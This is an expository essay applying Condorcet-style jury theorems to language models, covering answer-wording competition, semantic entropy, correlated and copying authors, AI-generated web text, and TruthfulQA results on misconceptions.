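*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect in real models. When GPT-3 had to choose the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare wordings by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is". This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33 to 58 per cent on OpenBookQA, a test of school science, but lowered it from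 74 to 63 per cent on the easy part of ARC, another school science test.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt removes most of the competition between different wordings of the same answer, although most people who ask a chatbot a question do not supply such a list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, listed the options and measured how much probability models gave to anything else. If the most probable option has 0.55 and the second 0.35, the remaining 0.10 cannot reverse their order, even if all of it belongs to other wordings of the second. With two solved examples in the prompt, wording could have affected at most 5 per cent of the choices of models that developers had trained to follow instructions. Listing the options did not always improve accuracy, however, and for some models trained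 only to predict the next token, accuracy fell substantially. Competition between wordings therefore probably explains only some of these models' errors.

### When the errors split

A split among wrong answers can also help the correct one win. Suppose that 40 per cent of texts correctly say the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, while 15 per cent each say 1930, 1931, 1933 and 1934. Most texts are wrong, but the correct year is the most common answer. List and Goodin's theorem covers this case, and a predictor that copies frequencies would answer correctly at a temperature near zero.

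It would do so without favouring truth over falsehood, because the same rule produced the myth about chewing gum. This complicates tests of whether models favour the truth. Krestnikov points out that if the correct answer makes up half the corpus and N kinds of error split the other half equally, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error only 0.5/N.

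There are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right, which is a fair point in favor of the wise-crowd argument. This seems a good reason to expect names, dates and numbers to be correct, because each has one standard form, while careless mistakes vary. It is a weaker reason when the truth needs explaining and the mistake is a catchphrase.

### Pooling answers by meaning

The obvious remedy for split wordings is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express the same answer:

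$$P(\text{meaning } m \mid c) = \sum_{y \text{ means } m} P(y \mid c)$$

In the chewing gum example, this restores the 0.60 to 0.40 split. Researchers can't list every string that expresses a belief, so they sample a few answers and group those.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use such groups to measure a model's uncertainty. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(m) log P(m), which is zero when all the answers mean the same and grows as they spread over more meanings. In the chewing gum example, the entropy is 1.50 if every wording counts as a separate answer and 0.67 if the answers are grouped into their two meanings.

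Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy indicates disagreement but does not choose an answer. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the size of a group of similar answers as the counterpart of a majority vote, and *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes using such groups to select an answer.

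Pooling fails when answers that agree are put in separate groups, because the vote is then split again. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that a model asked for the capital of Australia gave several answers that correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as a false history of the city. Because a short answer does not imply the extra claims in a longer one, the program put the answers in separate groups and recorded almost the maximum possible disagreement. Extracting a short answer before grouping avoided this.

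Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that standard tools for comparing sentences can rate matching answers as different and contradictory answers as similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, a tool that checks implication gave pairs such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" an average score of 0.29. A tool that compares general meaning gave answers that contradicted each other on the key fact an average score of 0.91. When they trained a tool to recognise whether two answers state the same fact, the average score for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Language models can also group the answers, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found them about 94 per cent accurate at this on short factual questions.

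Sometimes there is no single right way to group answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when a television service launched and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Their method treated these as different answers, though for most purposes they agree. *Calibrated?* (2026) calls grouping open-ended medical answers "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings may be valid at different levels of detail. The choice of grouping can change which answer wins. In the bridge example, 1932 wins if each year is a separate answer, but "the early 1930s" gets every vote if the groups are decades. If the groups are "1932" and "some other year", the wrong answer wins by 60 to 40.

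Even perfect grouping recovers only the model's total probability for each meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that these totals matched accuracy well for models without post-training that answered in a word or a sentence. When such a model gave its most probable meaning a probability of about 70 per cent, that meaning was correct about 70 per cent of the time. After post-training, or when the model wrote out its reasoning, the totals often no longer matched accuracy.

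If 70 per cent of thousands of independent, competent voters agreed on an answer, it would almost certainly be right. A language model's probabilities behave more like one forecaster's honest estimate than like shares of such a vote. With obscure facts, a model also seems to be unsure sometimes because it learned the fact poorly, even where the people who wrote its training text agreed. We therefore can't infer from its probabilities how many of those writers supported an answer.

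Pooling also doesn't help when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Here the false answer is the most common meaning among the samples, so counting answers by meaning still favors it.

### Questions without a correct answer

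Every jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the group decides. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that questions of taste may have no such answer, and that it is controversial whether moral questions do. A moral standard that a society had settled before the vote would satisfy this assumption, even if no moral facts exist independently of human beings.

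If no fact makes one film the best ever made, a person's probability of being right about it is undefined. Even if every writer in a corpus chose the same film, their agreement would not be evidence under a jury theorem, which applies only to questions with a correct answer. A model's output can still identify the film people praise most, which may help someone choose what to watch. "Which film do most critics prefer?" has a correct answer, but a survey of critics would establish it more directly than a count of praise in a corpus.

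Dietrich and Spiekermann think the real problem in politics is often ambiguity. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. A jury theorem could apply to either question once someone specifies which one is meant. Text about "the best phone" is ambiguous in the same way, since one reviewer means the cheapest good phone and another means the most powerful. Their sentences look like votes on one question, and next-token training pools them wherever the context doesn't distinguish them.

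### Very specific truths

Some questions have a correct answer that hardly anyone would pick. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the problem of incredible truths and give the example of a panel judging whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees Celsius. Even if it will, the evidence probably fits 2.2 or 2.4 about as well, so a sensible expert may well say no. Almost everyone also says no when the claim is false, so competence is high if the correct answer is no but can easily fall below one half if it is yes.

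Suppose that one in 50 such claims is true, and that each person accepts a true one with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.02. Averaged over all the claims, each person is right about 96 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large group always says no, so it is right 98 per cent of the time and wrong about every true claim. Each person still meets Condorcet's competence condition, because it concerns average accuracy. But each person is much more likely to be wrong about a true claim than a false one, so the votes are no longer independent, and adding people cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 98 per cent.

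An open question can do better. If the same people had to name the figure, 20 per cent might say 2.3, and that would win if every other figure got less. But plurality voting can fail with numbers. If four experts estimate 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 degrees, they tie, and nobody votes for the average, 2.3. For quantities, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a separate theorem, in which the average of many independent estimates approaches the truth if individual errors are not biased in one direction. A predictor that copies frequencies would choose one of the four written figures rather than average them, although a real model might generalise to one in between.

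The restriction to two answers is the easiest of the theorem's conditions to relax. List and Goodin's proof removes it, and pooling answers by meaning corrects much of the vote-splitting between different wordings of the same answer, at least for short factual answers. List and Goodin's theorem still requires independent voters with equal votes and a question with a correct answer. Each voter must also be more likely to choose the correct answer than any other single answer. This condition is weaker than p above one half, but checking it requires knowing which mistakes people share.

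## Independent voters and authors who copy

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, and so does List and Goodin's version for several options. People who write for publication rarely meet this assumption, because they look things up, often in the same places, and repeat what other people have written.

### Shared errors without contact

People who never communicate are not necessarily independent in the sense the theorem needs. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explain that assuming they are confuses causal independence, in which no vote influences another, with probabilistic independence.

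Suppose two historians who have never met look up the date of a battle in the same encyclopedia, which gives the correct date 90 per cent of the time. Each copies the date, so each is right with probability 0.9. The probability that both are right is also 0.9, whereas it would be 0.81 if they were independent. A reader of one historian therefore learns nothing more about the date from the other.

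Circumstances other than a shared document can also link jurors' votes. A noisy or overheated courtroom can impair every juror's judgment at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that the correct answer itself can link the votes. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, each juror is more likely to be right when the defendant is guilty. In each case, learning that one juror is right makes it more likely that the circumstances were favourable, and so more likely that the other jurors are right too.

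Agreement also doesn't prove dependence. Two people who are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) stresses that the theorem concerns whether people are right together more often than their competence alone would predict.

### The effective number of correlated voters

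Unequal output reduces the effective number of voters, and correlation does too. Take n people with equal votes and competence p, and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

because each vote varies along with the n − 1 others. Setting this equal to the variance for independent voters, p(1 − p)/n_eff, gives

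$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10. A group of 11 counts as 5.5 independent voters, a group of 101 as 9.2 and a group of 1,001 as 9.9. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reaches a similar conclusion about sources that give numerical estimates. A set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of adding another can fall very rapidly.

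*Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes treating a correlated group as roughly a Condorcet jury with n_eff members, and calls this the simplest starting point. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, this approximation implies that even an unlimited crowd is right only about 74 per cent of the time.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which everyone copies one common answer together with probability ρ, and otherwise everyone judges independently. At ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.6, a very large crowd is right 60 per cent of the time when it copies and almost always when it does not, which averages to 96 per cent. If each person instead decides separately whether to copy, the same correlation leaves a very large crowd right only 60 per cent of the time.

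### Copying an opinion leader

Suppose everyone can see one opinion leader's answer. Each person copies that answer with probability r and otherwise judges alone. The leader's answer and the private judgments are independent, and each is correct with probability p = 0.6.

Models of this kind go back to *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989), which also assumes that the leader is exactly as competent as everyone else. The paper studies two kinds of dependence and compares direct voting with indirect systems, in which groups vote first and a majority of the groups decides. In the simpler version here, a single crowd votes directly and the leader has no vote.

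When the leader is right, each person is right with probability r + (1 − r)p. When the leader is wrong, only people who judge alone can be right, so the probability falls to (1 − r)p. In a very large crowd, the share of correct votes settles near one of these two values. The crowd can therefore overrule a mistaken leader only if (1 − r)p is above one half, which means

$$r < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

At p = 0.6, the threshold is 1/6. If people copy less often than that, a very large crowd is almost surely right. If they copy more often, it sides with the leader and so is right 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how the majority's reliability changes with crowd size.

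| Voters | Nobody copies | Each copies with probability 0.1 | Each copies with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 91% | 74% |
| 1,001 | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 64% |
| 10,001 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 60% |

In the last column, adding people eventually makes the majority less accurate. When the leader is wrong, each person is right with probability 0.48, so a small group can still reach a correct majority by luck, but a large one almost never does. Each person is right 60 per cent of the time overall throughout the table, so measuring individual competence would not reveal the problem.

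The threshold is lower for less competent crowds: about 9 per cent at p = 0.55 and 2 per cent at p = 0.51. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two voters in this model is r², because copying links them only if both copy. A copying rate of 1/6 therefore gives a correlation of only 1/36, or about 0.03. Adding people to the crowd does not change this correlation.

*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to questions with several options and to voters of unequal competence. If the correct option leads its strongest rival by Δ in the average private judgment, a large crowd is sure to choose it, even in the worst case, as long as r is below Δ/(1 + Δ). For a yes-or-no question with p = 0.6, Δ is 0.2 and the threshold is again 1/6. If people choose the correct option with probability 0.4 and its closest rival with probability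 0.3, the threshold is 9 per cent.

The leader may also be better than the crowd. Once copying passes the threshold, a very large crowd is exactly as reliable as its leader, so a leader who is right 90 per cent of the time produces a crowd that is right 90 per cent of the time. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, point out an odd consequence. They assume that people copy reliable leaders more often, and they compare two leaders of a crowd with p = 0.55:

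- One leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and people copy that leader with probability 0.2. A very large crowd is then right 80 per cent of the time.
- The other is right 60 per cent of the time, and people copy that leader with probability 0.05. A very large crowd is then almost surely right.

A large crowd does worse with the better leader, even though anyone who copies that leader becomes more likely to be right. Similarly, because people rightly trust a respected reference work, its few errors can spread further than the many errors in a source nobody trusts.

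### Copying among people who write

Newspapers rewrite reports from news agencies, textbooks borrow from older textbooks, and travel writers check their facts in the same encyclopedia. In 2008, an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers and a book from a university press then used the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it. Someone who counted these publications would have found several apparently separate confirmations of the name, all of which came from one student's edit.

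Next-token training counts in much the same way, since each rewritten version is another occurrence of the claim. Removing duplicates from the corpus does not solve this, because a reworded copy is not a duplicate.

In practice, authors copy from several sources. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) cites a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if all voters rely on a small set of fallible sources, even a very large population cannot be more reliable than those sources. Suppose that a million authors each rewrite one of five agency reports, that each report is copied equally often, and that the reports are independently right with probability 0.6. The majority of the million is then right 68 per cent of the time, as often as the majority of the five. Several sources still tend to be better than one. Karge and colleagues note that the worst case is when all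 the leaders make the same mistake, which is equivalent to having a single leader.

Nobody knows the value of r for a whole corpus, and it must vary widely between questions. Almost everyone who writes about the date of a medieval battle learned it from someone else, so r is close to 1 for that question. Someone who writes that their new phone overheats has probably noticed it themselves, so r is lower for claims of that kind.

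Heavily copied text can still be accurate. Nearly everyone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia learned it from a book, a teacher or a map, and those sources are almost always right. A model trained on what these people wrote will be right too. But its answer is reliable because the original sources are, and a thousand more people repeating them would make it little more reliable.

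### Text written by language models

A growing share of new text comes from language models, which learned from earlier text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The estimate comes from a detection program and a statistical model, and includes pages written by people and edited by an AI system. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

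If a quarter of the pages about a question repeated one language model's answer, the copying rate would be 0.25. That is above the threshold of 1/6, so a very large crowd with p = 0.6 would be right only when the model was right. The real situation is less extreme, because the pages come from several models and many express the view of a person who used a model to improve the wording. But *Consensus is Not Verification* reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so several models may count as only a few sources.

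Training on such text creates a loop, because models learn from pages that earlier models wrote and then write more pages. A simple model of this process is the Pólya urn. It starts with three correct pages and two wrong ones, and each new author picks an existing page at random and repeats its claim. Each new page is right with probability 0.6, as in the earlier examples. But an early run of correct or wrong copies makes more of the same likely, and the share of correct pages can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that it settles above one half is 11/16, or 69 per cent. Pivato cites proofs that a crowd of this kind does not become infallible as it grows, though it remains more reliable than an individual.

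The urn is a pessimistic model of the web, since people sometimes check facts and correct mistakes, but it shows that a corpus can grow without limit while the evidence in it stays the same.

### Agreement among people who copy well

A defender of the wise-crowd argument can reply that people do not copy at random. If they tend to repeat true claims and ignore false ones, the number of copies is still evidence that a claim is true.

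The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this question for experts who agree with each other. Someone who repeats everything a source says would repeat a false claim as readily as a true one, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the source's own statement. Agreement does add evidence when it comes from someone who is more likely to repeat a claim if it is true. Suppose that each person who sees a claim repeats it 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten independent repetitions multiply the odds by about 58.

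David Coady, another philosopher, has replied that even people who repeat everything a source says may have chosen that source well. Suppose one source is right 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each reader has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one. A single reader is right 72 per cent of the time. In a very large crowd, most readers follow the better source, so the majority is right 80 per cent of the time. The crowd cannot be more reliable than that source, but the number of followers is good evidence of which source is better, provided the readers chose separately. If they all chose the source that came first in a search engine, the number of followers would reflect the search engine's ranking.

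Estlund makes the bolder claim that people can defer to a leader and remain independent of each other. In his main example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time, two voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, and each voter agrees with the leader on 60 per cent of questions. Estlund chooses the probabilities so that the voters are both right together 36 per cent of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. In a comparable case without deference, the voters are each right only 55 per cent of the time. Deference can therefore make voters more competent while leaving them independent of each other.

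Estlund adds that voters lose their independence if they choose at random when to follow a fallible leader. To keep it, they have to "add some wisdom" by recognising some of the occasions when the leader is wrong. Someone who follows a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten might do this by noticing when commercial pressure influences its opinions. If the newspaper is right 70 per cent of the time, following it on seven questions out of ten chosen at random would make the voter right 58 per cent of the time. Estlund's condition requires at least 70 per cent.

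Estlund's example is sound for two voters, but it does not extend to a large crowd. Independent errors average out, so if thousands of voters were independent, about 60 per cent of them would be right even on the questions where the leader was wrong. Their answers would then have no connection with the leader's, and each voter would agree with the leader only 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Estlund's voters agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time, which gives each of them a covariance of 0.02 with the leader. If voters are uncorrelated with each other, each accounts for a separate part of the leader's variance, and these parts cannot add up to more than the whole. This limits the number of such voters to

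$$n \le \frac{(0.8\times 0.2)(0.6\times 0.4)}{0.02^2} = 96$$

Estlund's argument may therefore apply to a committee, but not to millions of authors who rely on the same encyclopedia to any noticeable extent.

### When a large correlated crowd still finds the truth

The best reply is Pivato's proof that a large crowd can converge on the correct answer even if its members are correlated, as long as the average covariance between them shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. He credits Krishna Ladha with an earlier version for majority votes, and his own theorem also covers plurality voting, averages and several other rules.

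For a yes-or-no question, the reasoning is short. If σ is the average variance of a single vote and κ is the average covariance between two different votes, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\kappa$$

The first term approaches zero as n grows. If κ also approaches zero, the share of correct votes settles near its expected value, as it does for independent voters.

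Whether copying prevents this depends on how many separate sources people copy. Suppose each person copies a leader with probability 0.5, far above the threshold of 1/6, and that leaders and private judgments are right with probability 0.6. With a single leader, a very large crowd is right 60 per cent of the time. If the crowd divides equally among ten independent leaders, it is right about 89 per cent of the time. If every group of 100 people has its own leader, a crowd of a million has 10,000 leaders, and the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a thousand. The copying rate is the same in all three cases, but the number of sources grows with the crowd only in the last.

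Pivato shows that many social networks meet his condition. A network meets it if people are correlated only with their direct contacts and the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. A few people can even have enormous numbers of contacts, as is often the case in online networks. The result also holds when people discuss a question and move towards each other's opinions, provided that any one person's total influence stays within a fixed limit however large the crowd becomes.

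A corpus could plausibly meet the condition on questions that people answer from their own experience. Each new review of a phone may describe a different unit, and each new account of an illness may describe a different patient. Some correlation would remain, for instance if many reviewers received phones from the same faulty batch, but new authors would keep adding new observations.

The condition looks much harder to meet on questions that people answer by looking something up. If 30 per cent of authors rely on the same encyclopedia, 9 per cent of pairs of authors share it, however many authors there are. The average covariance therefore does not shrink, and the encyclopedia's total influence grows in proportion to the crowd. The number of surviving records of a medieval battle is more or less fixed, so nearly all new text about its date comes from existing sources.

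A crowd that fails Pivato's condition can still reach the right answer. With one leader and a copying rate of 0.1, the covariance stays at 0.0024 however large the crowd is, yet a very large crowd is almost surely right because the private judgments outweigh the copying. The same could be true of a corpus on questions where most authors have their own evidence and only a few copy.

Disagreement can help too. Pivato points out that negative correlations offset positive ones, which he cites as an argument for a free press and for trials in which two sides present opposing cases. On a controversial subject, a corpus contains text from rival camps, whose errors may partly cancel. But he warns that the harm from correlation within each camp may outweigh the benefit of opposition between camps.

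Pivato is cautious about applying his theorem to modern societies. In his network models, people form connections independently of their opinions, but in reality they seek out others who agree with them. He also observes that concentrated media ownership leaves most voters with very few independent sources of information. Much of the text in a corpus comes from people who read the same media. His theorem also requires every voter to lean towards the correct answer, which he suspects may be too optimistic because many people share the same biases.

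## Competence above one half and shared misconceptions

Even if no author copied another, a corpus would be a bad jury on any question that most people get wrong. If each of 101 independent voters has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Whether people's competence is above one half depends on the question.

### Competence by class of question

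A voter's competence depends on the class of questions being asked. Most adults would do reasonably well on a quiz that asks whether a given city is its country's capital. They would do much worse if the quiz covered only famous cities that are not capitals, such as Sydney, Istanbul and Rio de Janeiro. They may use the same method on both quizzes, answering yes whenever the city is famous, which gives the right answer for Paris and Tokyo but the wrong one for Sydney.

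Suppose that 80 per cent of questions are ordinary ones, on which each person is right with probability 0.7, and 20 per cent are traps, on which each person is right with probability 0.4. Average competence is then 0.64. The majority of 101 such people is nearly always right about the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong about the traps, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time overall. If votes were independent across the whole collection, it would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. More voters can't raise the 80 per cent figure, because the group already gets almost every ordinary question right and a bigger group does even worse on the traps.

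The majority is still right more often than an individual overall, 80 per cent of the time against 64. On a trap question, though, a person picked at random is right 40 per cent of the time, and the majority almost never is. Someone with a single question therefore needs to know whether it is a trap before relying on the majority.

### The dilemma

The votes in this example are correlated even though no voter copies another, because every voter does better on the ordinary questions. The covariance between two voters equals the variance of competence across the classes, here 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.0144, which gives a correlation of about 0.06. Within each class the votes are uncorrelated, but competence in one of the classes is only 0.4.

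Franz Dietrich argued in 2008 that this is a general problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann work through it for a court, in three steps that hold more and more of the circumstances fixed:

1. Average over all trials. Jurors are plausibly right more often than not, but their votes are correlated, because some trials are easier than others.
2. Hold the correct verdict fixed, for instance by considering only guilty defendants. This is the most common repair in the literature, and it removes any correlation that arises because guilt is easier to detect than innocence. The jurors still share the evidence and the courtroom.
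3. Hold every common cause of the votes fixed. If the jurors do not influence each other, nothing is left to connect their votes, so independence becomes plausible. But competence must now be above one half in every possible set of circumstances. One of these is a trial in which an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors would rarely get that one right, except perhaps when they were not paying attention to the evidence.

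If we try to avoid the dilemma by asking only about the question at hand, with its actual evidence, independence is defensible. Competence may well be above one half, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that nobody knows whether it is, because that depends on whether the evidence is misleading. We would usually need to know the answer already to tell whether the evidence is misleading.

### A theorem that allows for misleading questions

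Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution, called the competence-sensitive jury theorem in their encyclopedia article, keeps the third form of independence, which holds all common causes fixed. It replaces the requirement that competence exceed one half with a weaker condition, "tendency to competence". For any amount ε, circumstances in which competence is ½ + ε must be at least as likely as circumstances in which it is ½ − ε. For example, competence can be 0.4 in some circumstances if circumstances in which it is 0.6 are at least as likely. All voters still have the same competence in any given circumstances.

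Under these conditions, larger groups are more reliable. Adding two voters helps a group at p = 0.6 exactly as much as it hurts one at p = 0.4, because replacing p with 1 − p in the formula for the effect changes only the sign. The total gain is therefore at least as large as the total loss if 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4.

The law of large numbers gives the limit. Call the circumstances helpful if competence is above one half, neutral if it is exactly one half and misleading if it is below. A very large group is almost surely right in helpful circumstances and almost surely wrong in misleading ones, and in neutral ones it does no better than a coin toss. Its reliability therefore approaches

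$$P(\text{helpful})+\tfrac12\,P(\text{neutral})$$

If 70 per cent of questions are helpful, 10 per cent neutral and 20 per cent misleading, the limit is 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75. In the table, competence is set at 0.6 on helpful questions, 0.5 on neutral ones and 0.4 on misleading ones, which gives a weighted average of 0.55. The table compares this group with Condorcet's independent voters at p = 0.55.

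| Voters | With misleading questions | Condorcet's voters, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 63% |
| 101 | 74% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 75% | 99.9% |

With 11 voters, the two groups are almost equally reliable, so people would not notice the difference from experience with small groups. If a million authors in a corpus had written on a question, reliability would already be at its limit, and another million would not improve it.

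Average competence above one half is not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose that people are right with probability 0.9 on 60 per cent of questions and 0.45 on the other 40 per cent. An individual is right 72 per cent of the time and a majority of three 75 per cent of the time. With 101 voters the majority is right only 66 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 60 per cent as the number of voters grows, so a very large crowd is less reliable than one of its members. Tendency to competence fails here because a competence of 0.45 is common and a competence of 0.55 never occurs. Common misconceptions could easily produce this pattern, if people know most things well and a slight majority is wrong about the rest.

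The theorem accommodates shared sources better than Condorcet's does, because the contents of an encyclopedia that everyone consults are among the facts it holds fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann also see discussion as a benefit, since it turns private evidence into shared evidence, which should make each voter more competent. But the theorem requires that votes not influence each other, and authors who copy other authors violate that condition.

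### A test built from misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 misleading questions, which some people answer falsely because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The test is designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the model's training text. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 is not an imitative falsehood, because it reflects a failure to learn multiplication rather than something people often write.

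TruthfulQA contains 817 questions. Of these, 437 come from a first batch that was tested on the largest version of GPT-3, with the questions it consistently answered correctly removed. The other 380 are similar questions that were written later and not tested in this way. The best system was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and it gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question gave true answers to 94 per cent.

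Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

The scoring explains some of this, since "No comment" counted as a truthful answer and the smaller models were less informative. However, larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers and could not evade the question. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning the training text better, including its mistakes. To support this, they changed one to three words in the questions to make ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on those. The filtering is also less likely to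 have produced the result because the same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a family that had not been used to select questions.

The pattern resembles a jury with p below one half, which becomes less accurate as it adds members. But a larger model draws on roughly the same authors as a smaller one and reproduces what they wrote more accurately, which on these questions meant more falsehoods. The test can't measure how common such questions are, because Lin and colleagues deliberately selected them.

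### Who writes about misconceptions

For a corpus, the relevant competence is that of the people who write about a question. They may be better informed than the public or more committed to a false belief. No study seems to have compared these writers with the public directly on health topics or conspiracy theories, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of GPT-3's answers suggest writers committed to a particular view. When asked "Who really caused 9/11?", it blamed the US government, which is a minority view. People who accept the usual account seldom put the question that way, so most of the weight on possible writers after those words probably falls on people who reject it. Similarly, when asked what cold weather implies for global warming, GPT-3 called global warming a hoax. These are single answers to questions chosen to elicit errors, but they fit the idea that a question's wording can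 select a jury whose members are mostly wrong.

There is also evidence that informed people write about these subjects. Lin and colleagues supplied a source, such as a Wikipedia page, for the answers to each of their 817 questions, so accurate text existed on all of them. Much of what doctors and reference works publish about knuckle cracking was probably written to say that it does not cause arthritis. Most people who write about a health myth may therefore be right even if most of the public is wrong.

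Being well informed does not guarantee competence above one half. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, and a majority vote did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and reasonably allowed for that, but the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter.

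### How later models do

TruthfulQA's finding about size no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), an update from the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. On a new version, in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer, the creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, was probably close to human performance. The open models they tested could still improve.

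The update attributes much of the improvement to post-training. Models without it score well below chat models that are equally good at general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that post-training makes models more likely to give the true answer when they have learned it. Developers may even have aimed to improve scores on TruthfulQA or similar questions. But models without post-training also now seem to improve with size, though the update says it is unclear whether this holds when models write their own answers. It does not explain the change. Perhaps larger models make better use of corrections in the corpus, or use the context to predict a careful answer instead of a superstition. The test has also been public since 2021, so some models may have learned its answers from their training text.

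Scores on the test have become harder to interpret as well. The old multiple-choice version often listed several wordings of the same false answer, which made the true one stand out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* describes a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6 per cent on that version without seeing the questions. The new version removed this flaw but left other clues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a basic classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negations and hedging words they contain. It also didn't see the questions, but it picked out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to the study's project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. That is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the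 truth is often "No", but it means a model could score above chance by choosing denials.

These clues probably do not account for the differences between models. Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs with the strongest clues, which left 476 of 790 pairs and reduced their classifier's accuracy to near chance. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining pairs correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set.

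No comparable scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026, but the models of 2025 still had a related weakness. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that, in one family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately but favoured popular options just as strongly. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed the bias. It was weakest in models that reason before they answer.

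The progress on TruthfulQA is a good reason to trust current models more than GPT-3 on familiar myths, but it gives less support to the claim that their accuracy comes from the wisdom of crowds. Post-training that rewards true answers makes a model depart from the frequencies in its corpus, and it would be unnecessary on these questions if those frequencies already favoured the truth. The improvement in models without post-training is more ambiguous, since it could mean that most people who write carefully about these myths were already right.

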